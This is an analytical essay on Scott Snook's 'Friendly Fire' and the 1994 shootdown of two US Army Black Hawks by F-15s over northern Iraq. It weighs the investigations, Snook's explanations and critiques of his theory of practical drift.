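# Scott Snook's "Friendly Fire" and the theory of practical drift

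## What happened over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994?

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian-built type that the Iraqi military flew. Besides their crews, the Black Hawks carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, wrote a book about the accident, *Friendly Fire* (2000). In it he proposed a theory of practical drift, his term for the slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure.

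The accident puzzled people because so little seemed to be wrong that morning. The weather was clear and nobody was fighting. The pilots were experienced, and both flights were under the control of an AWACS, an Air Force radar aircraft whose crew tracked and directed the other aircraft in the operation. Flights had gone on for nearly three years, with over 50,000 flying hours and no major accident, according to a letter from John Shalikashvili, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The letter appears in GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. Shalikashvili wrote that there had been "not just one, but a series of safeguards", and that they had failed. An official at Air Combat Command, the Air Force command that the AWACS crew belonged to, later counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

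### Two chains of command

The flights were part of Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and 12 other countries began in April 1991 to protect and supply Kurds in northern Iraq after a revolt against the Iraqi government. The coalition closed the airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft. Military documents call this no-fly zone the tactical area of responsibility (TAOR). Within it, the coalition set up a smaller security zone that was also closed to Iraqi ground forces.

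The task force that ran the operation had its headquarters at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey. Its air component, also at Incirlik, ran the fighters and the AWACS. The Army's Military Coordination Center worked from Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq, and used Black Hawks stationed at Diyarbakir in Turkey to move supplies and staff and to visit Kurdish villages.

On paper, the air component also had some authority over the Army's helicopters. It held "operational control" of the Air Force's aircraft, the authority to command units and assign their tasks, but only "tactical control" of the helicopters, the narrower authority to direct their movements. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, point out that helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft in effect had separate control structures, which met only at the task force commander. When the mission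 changed in September 1991, the task force abolished the post that had handled communication between the Army center and the air component. It set up no other channel and did not update its operations plan.

The air component's director of operations published the Airspace Control Order, the written rules and procedures for all flights. He also issued a daily Air Tasking Order with flight times, radio frequencies and identification codes. The daily order listed "as required" instead of flight times for the Army helicopters because their schedules were too uncertain. The Airspace Control Order barred all aircraft from the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it by radar. The Army helicopters had an official exception for their frequent trips to Zakhu, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it.

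The director of operations supervised flights in real time through a mission director on the ground and the Airborne Command Element, a major or lieutenant colonel who flew aboard the AWACS as his "eyes and ears". Fighter pilots had to report unknown aircraft to this officer. The AWACS also carried a mission crew of about 19. A senior director supervised the en route controller, who handled aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone, and another controller, who handled aircraft inside it. An air surveillance officer led the section that identified everything else on the screens.

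As a further safeguard, coalition aircraft carried an electronic system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). One aircraft sends a query, the other's transponder returns a code, and a valid code appears on the first aircraft's display. Mode I is a general query with 32 possible codes, and the task force used one code inside the no-fly zone and a different one outside it. Each Mode II code is specific to a single aircraft. Mode IV is encrypted, which makes a friendly reply on it quite reliable.

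### From take-off to the missiles

The Air Force's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (the Accident Board) reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) reproduces its timeline. The Accident Board logged events in Universal Time, three hours behind local time.

The AWACS took off from Incirlik at 0736. The Black Hawks left Diyarbakir at 0822, and at 0921 their pilots called the AWACS from the edge of the no-fly zone. The en route controller answered and labelled the helicopters on the radar display. The helicopters were transmitting the Mode I code for flights outside the zone, and their pilots stayed on the en route radio frequency. Nobody on the AWACS told the pilots to change the code or the frequency.

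The helicopters landed at Zakhu at 0924, and their radar returns faded from the AWACS screens. The Army center was changing commanders that day, and the outgoing commander wanted to introduce his successor to two Kurdish leaders. At 0954 the helicopter pilots radioed that they were leaving for Irbil, a town much deeper in the zone, and the en route controller began to track them again. By then the two F-15s had been in the air for about twenty minutes, with orders to search the zone before the day's other aircraft arrived.

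At about 1012 the helicopters entered mountainous country, and the AWACS crew lost the helicopters' radar and IFF returns. The computer kept moving their symbol across the display at the last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that had marked it as a helicopter. The surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished automatically after 60 seconds. At 1015 the lead F-15 pilot checked in with the Airborne Command Element, who told him that nothing had changed since the morning's briefing. The fighters entered the zone at 1020. A minute later the AWACS crew removed the helicopters' symbol, which was the last visible reminder that they were there.

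At 1022 the lead pilot picked up a low, slow contact about 40 nautical miles away. He queried it on Mode I, got no friendly reply and reported the contact to the AWACS. The controller for the no-fly zone answered "Clean there," meaning he had nothing on radar at that spot. The pilot tried Mode IV. His display showed a friendly reply for about a second, then none for four or five seconds.

Over the next few minutes, the helicopters' IFF returns reappeared on the AWACS screens, intermittently at first and then continuously. When the lead pilot called again at 1025, from about 20 miles, the controller said "Hits there," meaning he now had returns at the same place. Neither he nor anyone else on the AWACS mentioned friendly helicopters.

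The lead pilot tried both modes once more without success, and the rules then required a visual check. Each pilot made a single pass. The lead pilot later told GAO that he had looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds, and the wingman estimated that he had looked for two to three. At 1028 the lead pilot called "Tally two Hinds" and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

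The lead pilot then told the AWACS that he was engaging and told the wingman to arm his weapons. He ran a last Mode I check, again got no reply, and at about 1030 fired a missile that destroyed the rear helicopter. The wingman shot down the one in front. Eight minutes had passed since the first radar contact. The helicopter crews were on a separate frequency and had heard none of the exchange between the fighters and the AWACS.

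### What the investigators found

The Accident Board worked from 15 April to 27 May 1994 and took testimony from 137 witnesses. Its president, Major General James Andrus, attributed the shootdown to "a chain of events" in a formal opinion that GAO reprinted in full. In his account, the chain began when clear guidance from the task force to its component organizations broke down. Those organizations did not understand their responsibilities and never fully integrated the helicopters' flights with the rest of the air operation. The AWACS controllers and the Airborne Command Element thought the helicopters were not an integral part of the operation, and AWACS crews did not routinely monitor them. The AWACS crew then made mistakes on the day of the shootdown. Finally, the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and his wingman, who could not confirm the identification, did not tell him so.

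GAO took up the case after a House committee held a hearing in August 1995, prompted in part by the victims' families. Its staff interviewed over 160 people. They did not overturn the Board's account of the chain of events, but found that the Board had mishandled the evidence on IFF and on the Airborne Command Element.

Andrus had concluded that the fighters received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were transmitting the wrong code. An Air Force review team later worked through the settings that the pilots said they had used. On several of the attempts, it found, the F-15s should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply regardless of the code. The AWACS was in fact receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters while the fighter pilots got nothing. The wrong code, which other Black Hawk pilots told GAO they also used routinely inside the zone, therefore does not account for the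 missing reply. (Leveson and colleagues describe this correction as one about Mode IV, but it concerns Mode I.)

Nobody has explained the Mode IV result. Andrus offered a list of possibilities:

- The pilots may have selected the wrong query mode.
- The fighters' equipment may have processed the signals incorrectly.
- The helicopters may have had the wrong codes loaded, a suggestion to which the commander of the US Army in Europe objected because nothing in the Board's report supported it.
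- Two helicopters replying close together may have garbled each other's signals.
- Mountains may have blocked the line of sight.

Testing did not narrow the list much. A few days after the accident, the wingman's set failed to display Mode IV test signals in a check, but two laboratories that took the fighters' equipment apart found no fault that would have affected its performance. One helicopter's transponder was gone, and the other was too badly damaged for technicians to say whether it had been fully working. The testimony is also uncertain. The lead pilot reported a positive Mode IV contact on the day of the accident, but nine days later he told the Board that it had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. He had forgotten to switch on his cockpit tape, and Leveson cautions that the pilots' stories changed considerably while they were under investigation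 for negligent homicide.

The Board had repeated as fact a former air commander's testimony that the officer serving as Airborne Command Element "had no decision-making authority". That commander had left his post several days before the shootdown. Other witnesses had contradicted him, including the director of operations, who had delegated time-sensitive decisions to the officers in that position. The Airspace Control Order made their direction final. About a week before the accident, one of them had called F-15s off an intercept, and the director of operations had backed him.

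The Board also did not discuss the pilots' duty to report an intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element. The pilots had spoken only to the AWACS controllers. The first volume of the Airspace Control Order would have allowed that, but the second, more detailed volume allowed it only if the Airborne Command Element was unavailable. The Board's legal adviser told GAO that the lapse had not seemed significant because the officer in that role already knew about the intercept. That officer testified that he had not intervened because he did not think the pilots were yet committed to an attack and had no idea they would act so quickly. GAO considered it hard to predict whether a direct call to him would have changed the outcome. Task force officials also complained to GAO of poor discipline among the F-15 pilots, which the Board's report did not discuss either.

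### Fourteen officers

The military investigated 14 officers for possible offences. Bowron (1998) gave the results in *Operation Provide Comfort*, GAO's later testimony to a House subcommittee. A court-martial acquitted one officer. Another received a letter of reprimand as nonjudicial punishment, and nine received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counseling. The Air Force took no action against the remaining three.

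Captain Jim Wang, the senior director on the AWACS, was tried for dereliction of duty. The officer who conducted the preliminary inquiry into the AWACS crew had advised against charging anyone with negligent homicide, because the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. Of the two pilots, only the wingman faced charges, for negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, and the Air Force dropped the charges. The investigating officer in his case thought it more likely than not that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman answered him, which would have relieved the wingman of any duty to identify the helicopters himself. The lead pilot, who made the identification, received a letter of reprimand.

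GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced these decisions, but it could not rule this out because the Defense Department refused to let GAO interview the officers who had made them.

In August 1995, six days after the House hearing, the Air Force Chief of Staff intervened after finding that several officers' performance evaluations did not mention their failure to meet Air Force standards. He wrote letters of evaluation for seven officers, including the task force commander. He also disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years and three AWACS crew members from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

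Starting the day after the shootdown, commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. Air Force accounts of the cause differed. Andrus traced the accident to the task force's command. A larger Air Force review, which reported in September 1994, concluded that the incident did not indicate a wider problem in the service. It blamed two breakdowns in individual crew performance: the AWACS crew failed to provide an accurate picture of the airspace, and the pilots misidentified their target.

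Princeton University Press, Snook's publisher, describes the shootdown as a tragedy that "on its surface makes no sense at all". Both official accounts list who failed and at what. Snook wanted to know why so many trained people had failed on the same morning, when the operation had so many safeguards and no one could show that any equipment had broken.

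## How does Snook explain what the pilots, the radar crew and the task force did?

Friendly fire from a US aircraft wounded Snook in 1983, while he was serving with the Army in the invasion of Grenada. He later earned a doctorate at Harvard in the study of how people act in groups and institutions. His book draws on the Accident Board's 27-volume report, more than 2,600 pages of trial testimony, and video from the cockpit and the AWACS. Many witnesses faced possible prosecution when they spoke, so this evidence is a better guide to what they did than to what they were thinking.

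Snook drew a causal map, a diagram in which arrows run from background conditions through the events of the morning to the shootdown. Many of the links need no further explanation. For instance, the helicopter crews did not hear the fighters because the two were on different radio frequencies. Snook turned the links that did need explaining into three questions: why the pilots misidentified the Black Hawks, why the AWACS crew did not intervene, and why the task force had never made the helicopters part of its air operations. He answered them with theories about individuals, groups and organizations respectively. None of the three accounts covers the missing IFF replies, which no theory of behavior can explain.

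### Why the pilots saw Hinds

Snook deliberately asked what the pilots thought they were looking at rather than why they decided to shoot. He took this approach from the organizational psychologist Karl Weick, whose theory of sensemaking describes how people interpret what is going on, usually from partial cues, and then act on that interpretation. Snook argued that asking about a decision leads back to the person who made it, which invites the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining conduct by character and overlooking the situation. His explanation combines an ambiguous view, a strong expectation and a wish to engage.

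The pilots passed the helicopters at about 450 knots, among mountains that limited how they could approach. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds carrying weapons under their wings. According to Leveson and colleagues, none of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training had shown those tanks. Fighter pilots learned to recognize aircraft from "beer shots", blurry images that imitate a glimpse at high speed, but they had little practice with Army helicopters. The Army had supplied the helicopter photographs and taken them from the ground, so they were of little use to a pilot looking down. The lead pilot compared what he saw with the silhouettes in a book he carried and decided the helicopters were Hinds.

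The lead pilot also had good reason to expect that the helicopters were not friendly. His was the first flight due in the zone that day, and almost everyone he dealt with had told him that no friendly helicopters were there. Snook suggests that such expectations filtered what the pilots heard as well as what they saw. The lead pilot had asked for confirmation, so he heard it in the vague reply "Tally two". A policy of minimizing radio talk made both pilots less likely to clear up such a reply.

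Snook explains the pilots' wish to engage by noting that fighter pilots rarely get a chance at combat in peacetime. He attributes the speed of their reaction to defensive responses that training had made automatic.

All this makes the misidentification easy to understand, but it explains less well why the pilots treated the supposed Hinds as enemies. US allies in the region flew Hinds too. The rules of engagement required pilots to consider, before firing, whether an aircraft might be lost, in distress or carrying a defector. The Accident Board found that briefings had simplified these rules and that some pilots did not know about the additional considerations. Identifying the helicopters correctly would not have fixed this failure of instruction.

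### Why nobody on the AWACS warned them

To explain what the AWACS crew did, Snook drew on research on teams, particularly the Harvard psychologist Richard Hackman's work on the conditions under which a group works as a real team. The crew met few of these conditions. AWACS crews trained in Oklahoma and went abroad for about 30 days at a time, and 14 April was this crew's first day working together. They were supposed to have two full simulator sessions before leaving but had only one. Some members missed it, and the task force's crew list changed again afterwards. The simulator used out-of-date maps and rules of engagement, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks.

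Snook also uses the idea of diffusion of responsibility, in which each additional person who could act makes it easier for the others to assume that somebody will. The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in a 1968 experiment in which students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

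People aboard the AWACS had many opportunities to make that assumption. After the accident, the surveillance section maintained that it was responsible for the area south of the 36th parallel and that the controllers identified everything to the north. The controllers thought that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft wherever they were. Air Force regulations supported the controllers. The task force had also put experienced staff aboard to help the new crew through its first flight. During the flight, one took a break in the galley and the other read a book and napped in the rest area.

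The bystander explanation works only if the bystanders knew something was wrong, and the sources disagree about what they knew. GAO states that the AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks were in the area. Leveson and colleagues think that most of those controlling the F-15s did not, with the possible exception of the en route controller. Even he believed the helicopters were near the edge of the zone. Their pilots had told him they were bound for "Lima", a code name for a town, and he had not looked it up. At his court-martial, the senior director explained that the crew had removed the helicopters' symbol because they assumed the helicopters had landed. The display also went in real time to commanders on the ground, and the crew did not want to send them a false position. If that testimony is true, the crew had stayed silent until then more because they were wrong about where the helicopters were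 than because they were waiting for one another to speak. Diffused responsibility better explains the last few minutes, when friendly IFF returns had reappeared on the screens and still nobody mentioned helicopters.

Leveson and colleagues also dispute Snook's explanation of why the en route controller never handed the helicopters over to the controller for the no-fly zone. The two controllers usually sat side by side, but a failed computer terminal had disrupted the seating that day. Snook argues that this interfered with their communication and led to the missed handoff. Leveson and colleagues object that the en route controller normally kept helicopters rather than handing them over, even when both controllers were in their usual seats. They grant that the two might have talked more about what was in the area if they had been sitting together, but say this was not guaranteed.

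The objection is strong, because a broken terminal cannot explain why a crew skipped a step that crews routinely skipped. But it weakens this detail more than Snook's wider argument. If crews also skipped the handoff on ordinary days, the explanation shifts from bad luck with the equipment toward the habits of the operation.

### Why the task force left the helicopters out

Snook's organizational account begins with Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, who studied companies in the 1960s. They found that the more an organization divides its work among specialized units, which they called differentiation, the more effort it must put into coordinating that work, which they called integration. The task force was highly differentiated. Its Army helicopter units and Air Force fighter units differed in equipment, altitude, base, chain of command and how far ahead they could plan.

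Snook used a scheme by the sociologist James Thompson to explain how coordination failed. In this scheme, units that merely share a resource, such as airspace, can coordinate by following common rules. If one unit's work feeds into another's, they need a plan. If each must respond to what the other is doing, they need to talk so they can adjust as they go. The task force relied on all three methods, and Leveson and colleagues document failures in each.

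The common rules did not reach everyone. The helicopter crews did not know that the no-fly zone had its own IFF code or that they were supposed to change frequency there. The task force commander testified that staff had told him the helicopters used the en route frequency as a safety measure. The F-15s had new anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not, so they could not have talked on the no-fly zone frequency unless the fighter pilots switched off the anti-jamming feature. The Airspace Control Order required the pilots to do so for several other types of aircraft with older radios, but it did not list the Black Hawk.

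Planning failed because the Army could not say far in advance where its helicopters would go. The weekly schedules it sent to the air component had too little detail to plan from. Its daily situation reports were more detailed, but they came too late for the next day's Air Tasking Order, and there was no procedure for sending them to the air component. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the air component's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

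That left the task force to coordinate by adjusting on the day. Fighters and helicopters could not talk to each other, so they depended on the AWACS crew to relay the helicopters' reports to the fighters. The Accident Board described this as the normal procedure. On 14 April it did not happen, and the task force had no backup.

The commander had reason to think that the arrangement worked. He often flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks, and it seemed to him that the AWACS was following them properly. He also flew F-16s, another type of fighter in the operation, and at F-16 briefings he saw the helicopters' schedules, which he assumed every squadron received. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. F-15s did not fly that low, and their squadron leader had made no such effort. The commander had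 asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, who might have noticed the difference, but the commander of the 17th Air Force told him that none could be spared.

This is the best supported of Snook's three accounts. It rests more on schedules, radios and written orders than on people's memories of what they were thinking, and the Accident Board and Leveson and colleagues largely agreed with him on the facts. Training policy also supports this account. Sheila Widnall, the Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in 1993 that flights supporting UN peacekeeping needed no special training programs and that briefings before each mission were enough. Eflein opens *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* with that statement and calls it "fatally inaccurate".

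### What "no culprit" claims

Snook wrote that he began each of the three inquiries angry or suspicious and came out "sympathetic and unnerved". He looked at every level for someone whose conduct was abnormal enough to explain the accident, but found no one. He concluded that the shootdown happened with "everyone behaving just the way we would expect them to behave".

Snook accepts that the pilots and the AWACS crew made serious errors, but he argues that accepted theories of perception, teams and organizations predict such errors from normal, competent people in those circumstances. Replacing the people involved with others of similar training would therefore probably not have made the operation safe.

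The claim is therefore about what a typical person would have done, and evidence can test it. But Snook made this prediction after the event. He already knew the outcome when he chose his theories, and he would have chosen different ones for a different outcome. If an AWACS controller had spoken up, research on teams could have explained that too.

### Discipline and haste

Some of the evidence most awkward for Snook's explanation comes from the operation's own officials. They told GAO that there had been a number of discipline problems among F-15 pilots, and that these led to the failure to contact the Airborne Command Element on 14 April. About a week earlier, an officer in that role had called off the intercept of an Iraqi aircraft because he feared a trap, and the F-15 pilots had at first ignored him. The director of operations then orally reminded fighter pilots that they had to report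 to the Airborne Command Element, but the Accident Board did not know about this reminder. Leveson and colleagues add that so many breaches of flight discipline had led to close calls that the operation held a group safety meeting about them in the week before the shootdown.

The officials also saw no reason for the pilots to hurry. They had designed the Airspace Control Order to slow such encounters and give commanders time to check. The helicopters were flying low and slowly and posed no threat to the fighters. One expert said a Hind could endanger an F-15 only if the fighter was practically parked in front of it. Officials told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had become more intense at the time, and one thought it might explain the rush to shoot. F-16s were due in the zone soon afterwards, and the task force commander suspected that the F-15 pilots did not want to leave them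 the credit for a kill.

These officials were not neutral, since military investigators had also looked into the conduct of several of them. Even if accurate, their complaints do not refute Snook outright. If F-15 pilots in general were careless about reporting, then two F-15 pilots who did not report were behaving normally for their group. Snook himself mentions the rivalry. But the complaints do change the meaning of "normal". Any pilot might mistake a shape seen for a few seconds at 450 knots, but ignoring the officer who can call off an attack is a local habit, one that commanders had noticed and tried to stop.

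Snook asked how the pilots came to see Hinds, but the rules required them to report an unknown aircraft before they had identified it. A theory of how people make sense of what they see can explain a sincere mistake about the target, but not why the pilots allowed so little time for anyone to correct it. To explain that, Snook has to rely on drilled responses and the wish to engage, the impulses that the reporting rule was meant to restrain.

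### Do the causal links hold?

Snook's causal map has also been criticized. Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004), in *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, carried out their own analysis, starting from the executive summary of the Accident Board's report, and compared it with Snook's. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, later called Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Ladkin, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, and referred readers to the earlier paper for the reasons. He added that Leveson shared his view. The objections she and her colleagues published are milder. She and her colleagues reject Snook's explanation of the handoff and treat his account of the pilots' haste as one possibility among several.

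Ladkin and Stuphorn used Why-Because Analysis, in which an analyst builds a graph of causes and checks every link. Workgroup RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, describes two tests. Under the counterfactual test, a supposed cause was necessary if the effect could not have occurred without it. Under the causal sufficiency test, the list of causes is incomplete if the effect could fail to occur with all of them present. The analyst can apply the tests to one small part of the graph at a time, and if every part passes, the whole graph passes.

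Some of Snook's explanations fail these tests. If crews regularly skipped the handoff, the failed terminal was not a necessary cause of the missed one. The conditions he lists for the pilots also seem insufficient to explain the lead pilot's certainty that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman had much the same view and similar training, and he also expected no friendly helicopters in the area, yet he testified that he did not identify them as Hinds. He gave that testimony while under investigation, and he fired anyway. Something besides the conditions Snook lists must have made the lead pilot so sure.

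How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who has to decide what to fix needs to know which factors were necessary. Social scientists usually settle for conditions that make an outcome more likely, which is what Snook's theories offer. Ladkin and Stuphorn also start from the Accident Board's account, which was wrong about the effect of the IFF code and the authority of the Airborne Command Element. Still, their standard is a fair test of "no culprit", because if the conditions only made the mistakes more likely, other people in the same positions might have avoided them.

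### The families' case

Relatives of the dead argued that so many admitted errors should have led to more than letters and one acquittal. At the House hearing, family members and others raised the issues of the pilots' discipline and their urgency to fire. Joan Piper, whose daughter Lieutenant Laura Piper died in one of the helicopters, made the case at length in *Chain of Events* (2001) and alleged a government cover-up in its subtitle. GAO had found no evidence of improper influence on the Accident Board, whose members it was able to interview.

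Leveson and colleagues report two points from Piper that bear directly on Snook's argument. The first is that people had seen the danger coming. Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, they had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto Black Hawks far too often, and had said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. The Black Hawks got new radios only after the accident. The second is that fighter pilots do not regard what happened as normal. Instructors have since told trainees that the wingman's calls were perhaps the worst radio work by any pilot in a combat intercept.

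Snook's book came out a year before Piper's and does not answer her directly, but it contains a reply of sorts. He writes that when he looked at the pilots as people trying to make sense of a situation, he realized he could have made the same "dumb mistake." He urges readers to begin with "good people struggling to make sense" rather than with bad people making poor decisions. This is hard to dismiss as the military protecting its own, because Snook was an officer who had been wounded by a US aircraft. There is also a practical argument for his approach, since punishing a crew leaves the next crew with the same radios and schedules.

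That is a reason to repair the system, which the families also wanted, but it does not show that the people involved should escape responsibility. Armed forces drill their pilots in identification and reporting because people tend to see what they expect to see, so a lapse being predictable is a poor excuse for someone trained to avoid it. The October complaint raises a harder question for those higher up, who had heard about the danger from the helicopter pilots and had six months to act.

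## What is practical drift, and does the case show it?

*Friendly Fire* (Snook, 2000) gives separate explanations for the pilots, the AWACS crew and the task force, each describing the operation as it stood on one morning. Even together, these explanations do not make clear how an operation with so many weaknesses could fly for nearly three years without a major accident, or why its safeguards then failed within minutes of one another. Snook therefore added a fourth explanation that covers all three levels and how they changed over time, which Princeton University Press calls a "dynamic, cross-level mechanism".

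Snook's account starts from practical action, his term for behavior that people learn by doing a job, that suits the task at hand, and that comes to seem legitimate because they repeat it and nothing goes wrong. Practical drift occurs when such behavior accumulates and local practice departs from written procedure. For example, a squadron has drifted if its pilots gradually stop making a radio call and newcomers learn from them that it isn't necessary, but one pilot skipping the call is not drift. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014), an honors thesis in psychology, adds that the change is unintentional. People want to get the work done, and nobody decides to abandon the procedure.

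### Coupling and the two ways of acting

Coupling means how strongly and how quickly events in one part of a system affect the others. A mistake in one unit of a loosely coupled system reaches the others slowly or not at all, while a tightly coupled system has no slack to absorb it. Snook treats coupling as a feature of the situation, so the same organization can go from loose to tight in minutes. At 0930 on 14 April, the Black Hawks were on the ground at Zakhu and the F-15s had not yet left Incirlik, so neither crew could harm the other. An hour later, the fighter pilots had fired on the helicopters.

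Snook also distinguishes two "logics of action" that people use to decide what to do. They may follow the rule or do what the task seems to need. An AWACS controller who follows the rule hands over every aircraft that crosses into the no-fly zone, while one who goes by the task asks what a handover would achieve for a helicopter about to land just inside the border. People shift between the two according to circumstances.

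### The four-part cycle

Two kinds of coupling and two logics of action give four combinations, which Snook arranged in a cycle. Leemann (2011) gives Snook's labels for them in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a column for safety professionals, and Bisbey describes the same four phases.

| Phase | Coupling | People go by | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designed | Tight | The rules | Stable |
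| 2. Engineered | Loose | The rules | Unstable |
| 3. Applied | Loose | The task | Stable |
| 4. Failed | Tight | The task | Unstable |

A phase is stable when the way people act suits how tightly their units are coupled. Tightly coupled units need rules because each has to know in advance what the others will do, while loosely coupled units can safely do what works locally.

The cycle begins when designers write rules for the worst case, an emergency in which every unit depends on the others. Leemann points out that they also have a selfish reason to be thorough, since nobody wants to be blamed for writing a poor procedure that led to an accident. The rules therefore tend to cover too much.

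Once the work starts, emergencies turn out to be rare. People follow the rules at first, partly to avoid punishment. With experience, they learn which steps make no difference on an ordinary day, and those steps begin to seem like a waste of time.

Practical drift is the move from the second phase to the third. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, and people ask their colleagues how to do a job instead of consulting the manual. For a while this is an improvement, because the work goes faster and no harm follows. Every uneventful day makes it harder to persuade anyone to go back to the original rules, an effect that Snook called "the seductive persistence of pragmatic practice". The danger is that people in each unit still expect the other units to follow those rules, even though their own unit has stopped. As long as the units hardly affect one another, nobody discovers that this expectation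 is wrong.

Eventually a rare event makes the units tightly coupled again. Each must then act on what it expects the others to do, but it bases those expectations on rules the others no longer follow. Snook blamed disasters on this "perverse combination of practical drift and tight coupling".

Managers respond by tightening the rules, which widens the gap between the rules and ordinary work, and the cycle starts again. In Snook's words, "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift". According to GAO, the Defense Department and the Air Force took hundreds of corrective actions after the shootdown, and one Air Combat Command team made about 140 recommendations. Some of these measures, such as white stripes on rotor blades, were not rules and should not drift in the same way, because they work whether or not anyone follows a procedure.

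### The AWACS handoff

The clearest example of this process in the case is the en route controllers' habit of keeping helicopters instead of handing them over to the controller for the no-fly zone. Helicopters usually stayed close to the border and spent little time inside. Leveson and colleagues reason that crews probably thought it inefficient to hand them over on the way in and again on the way out. (Snook himself blamed the missed handoff on a failed computer terminal, so his critics' explanation fits his theory better than his own does.)

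The habit did no visible harm while the helicopters stayed near the border. On 14 April they flew deep into the zone while fighters were searching it. Because of the shortcut, the controller talking to the F-15s was not responsible for the Black Hawks, and the en route controller, who was, assumed they were still near the border. He looked for the list of code names that would have explained "Lima" only after the accident, and eventually found it in the AWACS's surveillance section. Leveson and colleagues infer that crews did not commonly track helicopters by these names, or they would have kept the list closer to hand.

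Even this example does not fit the theory perfectly. The handoff rule covered aircraft in general, and nobody had written a procedure for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues say that crews adapted their fixed-wing practice to helicopters as best they could. That could be called drifting from a rule or filling a gap where there was none.

It is also uncertain whether the practice changed over time. Leveson and colleagues write that it had "probably evolved", but they cite no period when crews did hand helicopters over. Such evidence would have to come from people who had served earlier. A supplement to the Accident Board's report summarized interviews with former AWACS crew members, but GAO says only that the Board's president reviewed them and did not change his opinion.

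The triggering event was not especially rare either. GAO lists flights from Zakhu deeper into the zone, to visit Kurdish villages, among the helicopter detachment's normal tasks. Fighters and helicopters had also met before, since Black Hawk pilots had complained six months before the shootdown about fighters locking radar onto them. The encounter on 14 April was unusual because every other safeguard failed during it.

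The task force's leaders were also more aware of drift than the theory would suggest. They knew that practice over Iraq kept changing and that training in Oklahoma might not keep up. Leveson and colleagues say the leaders therefore put experienced staff, the "shadow crew", on each new AWACS crew's first flight to show them how things were really done. Crews stayed for only about 30 days, so local habits could last only if someone passed them on, and the task force had made that an official duty.

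### Sorting the departures

Drift in Snook's sense requires a written rule, a time when people followed it and a gradual movement away from it. Many of the departures from procedure on 14 April do not meet these requirements. The table sorts the main departures, using facts from GAO and from Leveson and colleagues.

| Departure | What is known | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks used the wrong IFF code in the zone | Crews did so routinely and did not know there was a separate code | A rule that never reached the crews |
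| Black Hawks stayed on the en route radio frequency | Staff had told the commander it was a safety measure | Approved exception, with some doubt |
| Black Hawks entered before the fighter sweep | They had official permission, but the F-15 pilots and AWACS crews did not know | Approved exception |
| En route controller did not hand the helicopters over | Crews normally kept them, and no helicopter procedure existed | Part drift, part rule never written |
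| F-15 pilots did not report to the Airborne Command Element | The rule was in writing, and the director of operations had just repeated it | Drift or lapse, depending on the witness |
| Task force abolished the liaison post in 1991 | It set up no other channel and did not update its plan | Formal reorganization |
| Helicopter detachment missed the scheduling meetings | Nobody had attended for three or four months | Possibly drift |
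| Shadow crew rested during the flight | One was in the galley and the other napped | Lapse |

The crews' practice on the IFF code differed from the written rule for a long time, but they did not know about the rule, so they cannot have drifted from it. If anyone drifted, it was the people who should have corrected the crews, and there is no sign that those people had once been stricter.

The radio frequency is harder to classify because the helicopter crews did not know they were supposed to change it. A habit may have formed before anyone justified it on safety grounds.

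Witnesses disagreed most about the pilots' failure to report. The Accident Board's legal adviser told GAO that management had let operations degrade so far that reporting "may not have been common practice". If so, this was drift. But the Board also had evidence that the two pilots had read both volumes of the Airspace Control Order. A called-off intercept had also prompted the director of operations to repeat the rule at a meeting of unit commanders. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the F-15 squadron, attended the meeting, but officials said that the fighter pilots all knew about the reminder and the intercept. On the evening of that intercept, several F-15 pilots had asked the officer who stopped it whether he was a "combat player". These pilots knew about his authority and resented it, which is quite different from drifting unintentionally into a more convenient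 routine.

The abolition of the liaison post has no obvious place in Snook's cycle. Leveson and colleagues describe it as asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. Such gaps can appear without anyone breaking a rule or taking a shortcut. The task force commander issued the operations plan on 20 July 1991, and the organization changed that September, so the plan was out of date within about two months. Similarly, the Air Force improved its radios, and the Army's became incompatible with them.

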